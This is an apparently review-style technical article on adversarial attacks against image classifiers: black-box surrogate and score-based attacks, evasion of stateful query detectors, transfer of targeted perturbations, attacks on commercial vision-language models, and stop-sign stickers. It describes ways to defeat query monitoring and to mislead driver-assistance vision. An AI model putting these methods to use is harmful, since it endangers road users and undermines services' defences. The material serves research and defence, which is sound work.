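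The surrogate in these ImageNet-based tests was a ResNet-18. The table compares EigenBA with SimBA-DCT, which follows the same add-or-subtract procedure but uses wave patterns as directions and needs no surrogate. Each cell lists EigenBA's figure first.

| Target and goal | Average queries when successful | Success rate | Average ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 383 / 804 | 98.6% / 98.6% | 3.62 / 3.10 |
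| ResNet-50, chosen label | 2,730 / 4,387 | 80.6% / 81.3% | 7.93 / 6.61 |
| Inception-v3, any wrong label | 968 / 1,625 | 95.7% / 93.5% | 4.63 / 4.25 |
| ResNet-50 with 1,000 different classes, any wrong label | 679 / 891 | 95.8% / 95.7% | 4.41 / 4.35 |

EigenBA used less than half as many queries in the top row, but its perturbations were 17% longer, which may explain some of the saving. The bottom row is a fairer comparison because the perturbations were almost the same length, and there EigenBA saved about a quarter of the queries.

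Zhou and colleagues left out three attacks that also use the surrogate's predicted probabilities. They acknowledge that these attacks are more efficient when both networks have the same classes, as in the top three rows.

The surrogate also has to be reasonably good. In a test on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues used a copy of the target as the surrogate and set some of its weights to zero. With 30% of the weights removed, EigenBA needed 195 queries on average, compared with 440 for SimBA-DCT. With half removed, it needed 700, so the attacker would have done better with SimBA-DCT, which uses no surrogate.

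### GSBA-K: estimating the boundary from scores

*GSBA-K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks several of the top predictions at once without a surrogate model. Its goal is easier than RisingAttacK's because the K chosen classes may appear in any order. The attack requires the target model to return the probabilities of all its classes.

The attack starts by adding 30 random, smooth noise patterns to the image, one at a time, and recording how the probabilities of the chosen classes change. A weighted sum of the patterns estimates the gradient. The attack moves the image along this estimate and repeats these steps until the chosen classes fill the first K places. The image has now changed far more than necessary, so a binary search between it and the original finds a point on the boundary, where the attack only just succeeds.

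GSBA-K then estimates the gradient again at the boundary and searches along a semicircle for another boundary point closer to the original image. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains this gradient and the original image. GSBA-K repeats both steps until it runs out of queries.

The weights favour patterns that help all the chosen classes. Suppose three chosen classes have probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12 at the boundary, and all three patterns below keep the image on the successful side of it.

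| New probabilities | Classes that rose | Total rise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.07, 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09, 0.07, 0.15 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The weight is the number of classes that rose multiplied by their total rise. The bottom pattern therefore counts three times as much as the middle one, although both have the same total rise.

Reza and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of photographs to test targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. Each attack had to make the classifier's top K classes for one photograph in a pair match those for the other. The table shows success rates for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 4, except in the last column.

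| K | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 40,000 queries | 40,000 queries, norm at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 71.6% | 92.2% | 98.6% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 45.1% | 75.6% | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 27.3% | 55.5% | 78.8% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 15.0% | 39.2% | 63.4% | 22.0% |

Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a strong earlier method, to several classes. With 40,000 queries and the limit of 4, it reached 79.6% at K = 1 and 19.7% at K = 4.

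Even so, attacking a classifier is harder without the weights. RisingAttacK succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on a ResNet-50 at K = 1, with an average norm of 0.61. GSBA-K's lists were probably also easier than RisingAttacK's random ones, because classes that a network ranks highly for the same photograph tend to be related.

Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries than targeted ones. GSBA-K changed the top prediction for 85.3% of images with 5,000 queries and a perturbation norm of at most 2.

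### What each attack costs

| | Surrogate training | EigenBA | GSBA-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target must return | A label | A label and the probability of one class | The probabilities of all classes |
| The attacker needs | About 100 images and a network to train | A trained network for similar images | Only the image to alter |
| Queries | 800 to 9,600 in total | 383 per image for any wrong label, 2,730 for a chosen one | Thousands per image, up to 40,000 in the tests |

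For an attacker with many images, training a surrogate takes far fewer queries than attacking each image separately, because the finished surrogate can produce perturbations without further queries. The 6,400 queries in the digit experiments covered 10,000 test images. EigenBA averaged 518 queries per image on ResNet-50, counting failures, so 10,000 photographs would take about 5.2 million. But digits are small and simple, and Papernot and colleagues found that training a surrogate takes more queries when inputs are larger and targets more complex.

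EigenBA also requires the attacker to do a lot of computing. In the 2020 preprint of *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, Zhou and colleagues average neighbouring pixels to reduce the computation needed for the singular value decomposition.

A service can make EigenBA and GSBA-K harder to use by returning less information. It can shorten the list of probabilities or add noise to them, as Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. If it returned only the top five classes, an attacker usually couldn't see the probability of a chosen class at the start, when it is close to zero. An attacker could still train a surrogate if the service returned only a label. Other attacks also work with labels alone, although Lee and colleagues say these often need tens of thousands of very similar queries.

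Query limits would affect GSBA-K most. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a 40,000-query attack would take 40 days, while EigenBA could often finish an untargeted attack within hours. But an attacker with several accounts can divide the queries among them.

### Whether monitoring catches the attacker

Most query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, so a service can try to detect them by looking for similar queries, a method called stateful detection. Blacklight, one such detector, cuts each image into short stretches of pixels, rounds their values, and stores a hash, or numerical fingerprint, of each stretch. It flags a new query that shares too many hashes with earlier ones. It compares queries from all accounts, so an attacker can't avoid the comparison by using several accounts.

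Harmless queries, such as successive frames from a security camera, can also be similar, so Lee and colleagues added a second check. The probability of the original class tends to drift over the course of an attack because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Their detector collects at least 15 similar queries and then tests statistically for this drift.

They mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills, and repeated this for five attack methods. The table shows the average results on ImageNet.

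| Detector | Attack queries detected | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

On average, the new detector identified an attack within 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. EigenBA and GSBA-K need hundreds or thousands of queries, so a service that blocked attackers once it detected them would stop most of these attacks. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test the detector against either method, or against surrogate training, which starts from many different images.

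At a false-alarm rate of 6%, a million harmless queries would set off 60,000 alarms, which would be hard to manage on a busy service. Ordinary traffic may contain fewer near-identical pictures than this test did, which would lower the rate. In a separate test on sequences of 50 successive camera stills, the detector raised no false alarms. A scene that changes gradually, for example at dusk, could still produce the kind of drift the detector is designed to detect.

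Attackers can also adapt to the detector. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one randomly chosen pixel in each stretch enough to alter its rounded value, so the fingerprints no longer matched. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) similarly reports that Blacklight detected nearly all the rival attacks but missed a randomised version of the paper's own attack.

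To make this evasion harder, Lee and colleagues add secret random numbers to the rounding. They report that OARS, an attack that probes a detector to find how much noise will evade it, then needed so much noise that it no longer produced a successful adversarial example. That is encouraging, but they designed both the defence and the test. Stateful detection also can't catch an attacker who prepares the perturbation on another network, without querying the target, and relies on it to transfer.

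## Whether perturbations carry over from one model to another

An attacker who relies on transfer can't be sure that a perturbation made on a surrogate will work on the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, says that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer. Much of that variation depends on the attacker's goal, because causing some error on an unseen model is far easier than making it output a chosen label.

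### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both untargeted and targeted attacks on large networks. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, computed perturbations on one network and ran the altered images through the other four. For the targeted attacks, they chose labels far in meaning from the true ones. They then optimised each perturbation against four networks at once and tested it on the fifth.

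The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on a network that had no part in making the perturbation.

| Target | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
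| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

GoogLeNet was the easiest network to mislead with one surrogate model. But getting it to predict a chosen label was harder than for any other network, even with four surrogates.

These perturbations were large. Liu and colleagues measured them by root mean square deviation (RMSD), the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. On the 0–255 scale, the RMSD was about 23 with one surrogate. With four, it was about 17 for untargeted attacks and 30 for targeted ones. By comparison, a perturbation within the usual limit of 8/255 has an RMSD of at most 8. When they kept the RMSD below 2, the surrogate still misclassified the images, but the attacks transferred poorly. Larger perturbations did not help targeted attacks transfer from a single surrogate.

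*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) points out that an untargeted attack is equivalent to a targeted attack on the easiest label. The easiest label may differ between networks, but this doesn't matter to an attacker who accepts any error. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five networks gave to images in a two-dimensional slice of image space around a photograph of an anemone fish. The edges of the region with the correct label lay in similar places for all five. Just beyond the edge, the three ResNets gave the same wrong label, "orange". Farther out, the networks disagreed. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the slice, so a targeted attack confined to the slice would have failed for most labels.

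Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and network design they didn't know. Of the targeted images made on four surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 18% received labels close in meaning to the target. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai uses different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers judged the matches subjectively.

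### Why an attack must overshoot the boundary

An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes may fall short of the boundary of another model. Suppose the surrogate is the toy classifier, where cat leads dog by 0.3 and the dog row minus the cat row is (−3, 3, 1, −1). The shortest change that closes the gap is (−0.045, 0.045, 0.015, −0.015). The target has the same gap, but its row difference is (−3, 1, 3, −1). On the target, the change raises dog relative to cat by only

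3 × 0.045 + 1 × 0.045 + 3 × 0.015 + 1 × 0.015 = 0.24

Cat still has the highest score, by 0.06. If both boundaries are equally far away and c is the cosine of the angle between the two row differences, the perturbation has to be 1/c times as long as the shortest one. Here c is 0.8, so this target requires a perturbation 25% longer, and DeepFool's final step, which lengthens it by 2%, wouldn't be enough.

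Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance from inputs to the decision boundaries of networks trained on MNIST digits. In the direction of an attack on the surrogate, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average in ℓ2 norm, and the distance to a second network's boundary differed by 0.32 on average. A perturbation of length 5 would usually cross both boundaries, while one that overshot the surrogate's boundary by 2% would go only 0.03 past it, much less than the average difference. When the second network was trained on adversarial examples, the average difference grew to 0.63, still much too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

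A minimal perturbation can also exploit an error that only one network makes. In Liu and colleagues' slice, VGG-16 had a small patch of wrong labels inside the region with the correct label, and none of the other networks did, so only VGG-16 would misclassify an image in that patch.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks on ImageNet were almost perpendicular, a much larger angle than in the toy example. They took this as evidence against the suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that perturbations transfer because they align closely with the models' weights.

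The perturbations may have transferred anyway because they were so long. In a 224 by 224 photograph, an RMSD of 23 corresponds to about 18% of the average image's ℓ2 norm, roughly 90 times the 0.19% that DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet. By the 1/c rule, a perturbation that long could cross another network's boundary even if the cosine between the two networks' gradients were only about 0.011. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so gradients that look perpendicular may still be aligned closely enough for the perturbation to transfer. This estimate is rough because the linear approximation is inaccurate over such distances.

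### Stronger attacks and the rank of the true class

Many researchers believed that iterative attacks transfer worse than FGSM because they overfit the surrogate. *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* attributes this belief partly to how researchers compared the attacks. They usually set the step size to the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps, which made the iterative perturbations smaller than FGSM's in ℓ2 norm. With a fixed step size and enough steps, the iterative attack transferred better than FGSM.

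The paper also measures how far the true class falls in the ranking of 1,000 classes. The table compares three losses for an untargeted attack computed on ResNet-50, with perturbations limited to 16/255. The margin loss lowers the true class's logit relative to the highest logit among the other classes, while relative cross-entropy lowers it relative to the average of all the logits.

| Loss | True class's rank on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121: success | DenseNet-121: rank | Inception-v3: success | Inception-v3: rank |
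|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 427 | 98.1% | 78 | 76.8% | 39 |
| Cross-entropy | 807 | 99.3% | 221 | 82.4% | 90 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 99.2% | 483 | 83.0% | 142 |

Whether stronger attacks transfer better depends on the measure used. The attacks have nearly the same success rate on DenseNet-121, but the loss that lowered the true class's rank the most on the surrogate also lowered it the most on both targets.

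These attacks control the rank of a single class, so the results don't show whether an ordered list would transfer. The RisingAttacK paper didn't test transfer, and no independent group appears to have published such a test. The attack probably transfers poorly because it searches for the smallest perturbation that works on the surrogate. For a single target on ResNet-50, its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.61, while a limit of 16/255 per pixel allows a norm of up to 24. A longer list would also have to keep its order on the second network.

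### Longer optimisation with a simpler loss

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that targeted transfer had looked almost impossible partly because researchers stopped their attacks too soon. Most had used 20 steps or fewer. According to *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), untargeted attacks converge in about 10 steps, but targeted ones need about 300. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps, which took about three seconds per image.

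One study combined three existing methods for keeping a perturbation from fitting the surrogate model too closely. The first adds up gradients from earlier steps to steady the direction. The second smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, which approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image. The third randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. Only the third substantially improved targeted transfer on its own.

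Zhao and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss. Write z for a logit, p for a probability and t for the target class. The two losses and their derivatives with respect to the target's logit are:

| | Loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −zₜ + log Σ exp(zⱼ) | pₜ − 1 |
| Logit loss | −zₜ | −1 |

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target class, while the derivative of the logit loss stays constant. The table shows the share of images that a second network classified as the target class, first for cross-entropy and then for the logit loss. Perturbations were limited to 16/255 in every attack.

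| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 42.6% / 72.5% | 30.4% / 62.7% | 4.1% / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.4% / 43.7% | – | 10.9% / 38.7% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 0.6% / 11.2% | 0.1% / 13.2% | – | 0% / 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% / 2.9% | 2.9% / 5.3% | 2.0% / 3.7% | – |

After 20 steps, attacks using the two losses transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at similar rates, 26.9% and 29.3%. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) later repeated the logit attack between these networks and reported a 71.8% transfer rate after 300 steps, close to the original result.

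A shrinking derivative doesn't fully explain the difference. These attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so making the whole gradient smaller doesn't change the step unless rounding errors interfere. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to a weighted average of the other classes' logits, with most of the weight on the classes the surrogate scores highest. The logit loss ignores the other classes, which may make it less dependent on one network's errors.

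*Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports a related explanation from earlier work, that transfer suffers when the target class's logit stops rising relative to the others. A larger lead on the surrogate makes the attack more tolerant of differences between the two networks' decision boundaries.

#### Perturbation size, architecture and the number of surrogates

Additional surrogates can partly make up for a smaller perturbation. Zhao and colleagues measured the logit attack's targeted success on DenseNet-121 with ten target classes:

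| Limit | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Four ResNets as surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 75.9% | 99.4% |
| 8/255 | 44.5% | 92.6% |

Extra surrogates can help even when they don't resemble the target. In *Investigating Top k*, adding DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-50 surrogate raised targeted success on VGG-16 from 59.8% to 81.7% and on Inception-v3 from 9.3% to 30.7%. Defended models are also vulnerable to ensembles. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defences for perturbations made on four undefended networks.

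Similar architecture matters less for transfer than one might expect. In untargeted tests by Liu and colleagues, perturbations computed on VGG-16 misled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those computed on ResNet-101 or ResNet-152. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts between layers in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make these networks better surrogates, and that Inception-v3's unusual design may protect it. They leave an explanation of the low success rates on Inception-v3 to future work.

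The choice of target class also affects transfer. When Zhao and colleagues moved the target from second to last place in the original class ranking, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 52.8% with the logit loss and from 89.9% to 25.1% with cross-entropy. Testing only the easiest targets would therefore make cross-entropy look like the better loss, even though it succeeded less than half as often as the logit loss on the last-ranked targets.

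Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images, made on all four networks, to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. For each image, it returned up to ten labels with a confidence of at least 50%. The target or a similar class was among these labels for 18% of the images, and the true class was missing for 51%. The images were within the 16/255 limit, so their RMSD was much smaller than that of the images Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai.

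An attacker can train a network to generate perturbations instead of optimising one for each image. Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* that a trained generator needs only one pass per image, while iterative attacks need many gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues tested a generator-based attack that required a separate generator for each target class. With one surrogate, it did slightly better than the logit attack on DenseNet-121 at 16/255 (79.6% against 75.9%) but worse at 8/255 (37.5% against 44.5%).

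### What different models have in common

#### Shared predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same fragile but useful patterns. They define a feature as a number f(x) computed from an image x. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. If the average is 0.5 but an attacker can lower y × f(x) by 0.8 on each image, the feature helps on ordinary photographs but, on average, points to the wrong class under attack.

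Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information. They perturbed every training image until a standard network assigned it a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

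In one version of the training set, each original class always received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. Networks trained on that version still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With randomly chosen labels, accuracy was 63.3%.

If shared features cause transfer, network designs that learn more from these perturbed images should also be more vulnerable to perturbations from the network that made them. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern using perturbations from a ResNet-50, though they tested only five designs. Nakkiran's work also supports this explanation. He designed perturbations not to transfer, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. His result also shows that some adversarial examples do not rely on useful features.

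The theory that perturbations transfer because networks share features doesn't easily explain why transfer is so lopsided. With the logit loss, perturbations from ResNet-50 made VGG-16 predict the attacker's chosen label in 62.7% of cases, but those from VGG-16 did the same to ResNet-50 in only 11.2%. Two networks share the same features whichever one the attacker starts from, so the theory would need a further assumption, for example that VGG-16's perturbations rely more on features the other network doesn't use.

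When Zhao and colleagues removed the size limit on targeted perturbations, the perturbations began to resemble the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on robust patterns that people can also recognise, while fragile features are enough for untargeted transfer. However, Ilyas and colleagues used targeted attacks with small perturbations to make the images for their retraining experiment, and new networks learned the target classes from those images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a way to reconcile the two views by arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

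#### Overlapping directions

Tramèr and colleagues explained transfer by geometry. If two networks are each vulnerable in many directions, some of those directions will probably coincide. In the linear approximation, when a boundary is a distance d away and the perturbation may have length ε, the largest number of perpendicular directions that reach the boundary is about

(ε / d)²

Doubling the allowed perturbation length therefore quadruples the number of directions, which helps explain why larger perturbations transfer better. The formula follows from a lemma in the paper, but the paper's verbal summary reverses the relation to perturbation size.

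In tests on digits with perturbations of length 5, Tramèr and colleagues counted the perpendicular directions that worked on a surrogate and on a second network. They also tried random mixtures of these directions.

| Networks | Directions on the surrogate | Directions that transferred | Mixtures that misled the surrogate | Mixtures that misled the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
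| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for photographs. Evidence from colour images is limited. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 adversarial examples for each of three CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence that those made on hardened surrogates lie in relatively few dimensions.

Transfer isn't inevitable under this theory. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both kinds of model are vulnerable to direct attack.

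#### What an ensemble adds

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, a paper presented at a 2025 conference, tried to explain mathematically why extra surrogates help. They imagine drawing models at random from a large family and define an image's transferability as its average loss over that family. The transferability error is the gap between that loss and the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause. With a squared loss, the average splits exactly into two parts:

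average loss = (average prediction − true label)² + variance of the predictions

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

An example with two models shows a problem with the second part of that advice. In it, the true label is +1, and a model is wrong when its output is negative.

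| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | −1.0 | −0.6 | 3.24 | 0.04 | 3.28 |
| Perturbation B | −1.8 | 0.2 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 4.24 |

If transferability is measured by average loss across two models, a perturbation that causes errors in only one of them can count as more transferable than one that causes errors in both. This is because disagreement between the models can raise the loss without producing more errors.

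Yao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the transferability error. For surrogates of the same complexity and independence, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates, so halving it takes four times as many surrogates. The bound is also lower when the surrogates are simpler or depend less on one another. The main derivation assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same family of models, which someone attacking a commercial service usually can't check.

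Yao and colleagues trained 54 small fully connected and convolutional networks and used them as surrogates to attack a ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Adding surrogates, up to 18 in a single attack, consistently raised the success rate. The diversity term was about ten times smaller than the loss during the attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell as the number of surrogates rose, while the success rate kept improving. The experiments therefore support using more surrogates but provide little evidence that diversity in this sense helps.

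### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and respond in text. They have no fixed list of classes, so a targeted attack tries to make the model describe content that the attacker chose and that a person wouldn't see in the image. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduces M-Attack, which relies on transfer.

According to the M-Attack paper, earlier targeted attacks often failed on commercial models because the perturbations contained too little meaningful detail, so the models ignored or misinterpreted them. M-Attack encodes details of the target content in local regions of the image and concentrates the changes in the areas that carry the most meaning. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that targeted transfer depends on patterns that different models associate with the target.

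The paper reports success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It also reports good transfer to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it does not claim rates above 90% for them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the 18% on Google Cloud Vision. That service returned a list of labels, whereas a vision-language model returns sentences, so a researcher has to decide how closely a description must match the target to count as a success. Such a decision can change the result considerably. In the Clarifai test, the success rate on the same images was 76% if any unrelated label counted, but 18% if the label had to be close to the target.

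## Traffic-sign recognition

Many new cars read traffic signs by passing images from a camera behind the windscreen to a neural network. An attacker can change either the captured image or the scene in front of the camera.

FGSM, PGD and RisingAttacK adjust individual pixel values, so using them on a car requires access to the data travelling between the camera and the classifier. The attack tool in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) exploits GigE Vision, a common protocol for sending camera images over a network, to insert whole or partial images into the video stream. An attacker who can do that has little need for a faint perturbation, because inserting a picture of an ordinary stop sign can make the driver-assistance system stop the car. The attacker would also have to compute perturbations fast enough for live video. RisingAttacK took 0.6 seconds per image for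 its simplest task on a ResNet-50, and a camera recording 20 frames per second captures 12 frames in that time.

An attacker can change the sign itself without access to the car. In their survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Gupta and Passerone rate attacks on cameras, such as putting up a printed patch, as needing only a line of sight and little skill. But the change has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, and the attacker can't control the background. It must also be coarse enough for the camera to pick up and use colours that a printer can reproduce.

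Public accounts sometimes fail to distinguish physical attacks from digital ones. North Carolina State University's *AI Networks Are More Vulnerable to Malicious Attacks Than Previously Thought*, the press release for QuadAttacK, suggests that slightly different stickers could make an AI system mistake a stop sign for a mailbox or a green light. QuadAttacK's experiments used only digital photographs and included no stickers or sign classifiers.

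### What printing does to a digital attack

Digital attacks work on traffic signs much as they do on other images. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack to make a classifier label a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether such changes survive printing. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the photographs to the sign, and computed perturbations on two networks, the object detector YOLO and a sign classifier they had trained themselves. They used FGSM, L-BFGS, and a version of FGSM that takes many small steps, then printed the results on A4 paper. The FGSM perturbations were very large, changing pixel values by 51 on the 0–255 scale.

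The table shows how often YOLO found the stop sign. There were 100 signs in the upper half and 30 in the lower half.

| Perturbation | Digital image | Print at 0.5 m | Print at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM, made on YOLO | 0% | 57% | 29% |
| Many steps, made on YOLO | 0% | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, made on YOLO | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| None | 14% | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM, made on the classifier | 0% | 47% | 7% |
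| Many steps, made on the classifier | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS, made on the classifier | 3% | 67% | 34% |

YOLO did poorly on the unaltered digital images because close cropping had removed the background. The printed signs had a background again, so the digital and printed columns are not directly comparable, but each attack can be compared with the unaltered signs in the same column.

At half a metre, the many-step attack on YOLO still cut detection by more than half, but at a metre and a half it made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the perturbation, so a moving car would misread a sign only briefly and could correct the error by taking a majority vote over many frames. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake, though it classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames.

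The paper's title is broader than its results support. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could cause few additional misses. FGSM perturbations made on the classifier also became more effective with distance, probably because their patterns were coarser, as Lu and colleagues point out. Most importantly, none of these attacks was designed to work from more than one viewpoint.

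### Stickers designed for many viewpoints

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, included the viewing conditions in the optimisation. Instead of minimising the loss on a single image, they minimised the average loss over many views of the same sign:

average over views i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ)), target) + λ‖δ‖

Here f is the classifier, L is the loss, xᵢ is one view of the sign, and Tᵢ transforms the perturbation δ to match that view, for example by rotating it when the sign is rotated. The last term keeps the perturbation small. The views included real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and artificially cropped, brightened and distorted copies. Another term penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce well.

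An example with four pixel values shows why averaging helps. Suppose the score for "stop" leads the score for "speed limit" by 0.3 at each of two distances. The speed-limit row of the Jacobian minus the stop row is (−3, 3, 1, −1) up close and (1, 3, −1, 3) from farther away. The table shows how much of the lead a perturbation of length 0.1 removes.

| Direction of the perturbation | Up close | Farther away |
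|---|---|---|
| Along the close-up difference | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Along the sum of both differences | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first perturbation is stronger up close but fails from farther away. The second exceeds 0.3 at both distances.

Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. Its accuracy was 95.7%. The researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed signs from a car travelling at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier output the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

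| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These results show that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when distance and angle change, which Lu and colleagues had doubted. However, the researchers attacked two classifiers of their own, using the models' weights. Some successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

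The stickers were plainly visible. Eykholt and colleagues made them look like vandalism, hoping people would ignore them, but the paper reports no test of how drivers react.

### Whether a moving camera defeats the attack

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it, but a car has to find the sign first. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the Eykholt group's images and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

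Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a sign closely and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern's position within the box changes from frame to frame. Resolution may also matter, because the sticker study's classifiers took 32-by-32-pixel images of signs as input, while each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64 pixels. An attacker might therefore have to change more pixels to mislead YOLO.

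Eykholt and colleagues then repeated their test with partly random crops. The stickers still produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They produced any wrong label, including the chosen one, in 90% of cases on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN. On these classifiers, at least, inaccurate cropping weakened the attack but did not stop it.

Physical objects can also fool detectors when their patterns are computed on a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although they needed large perturbations. The sticker researchers extended their method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), using posters and stickers to hide objects from YOLO v2 at distances of up to 30 feet. They left moving vehicles for later work.

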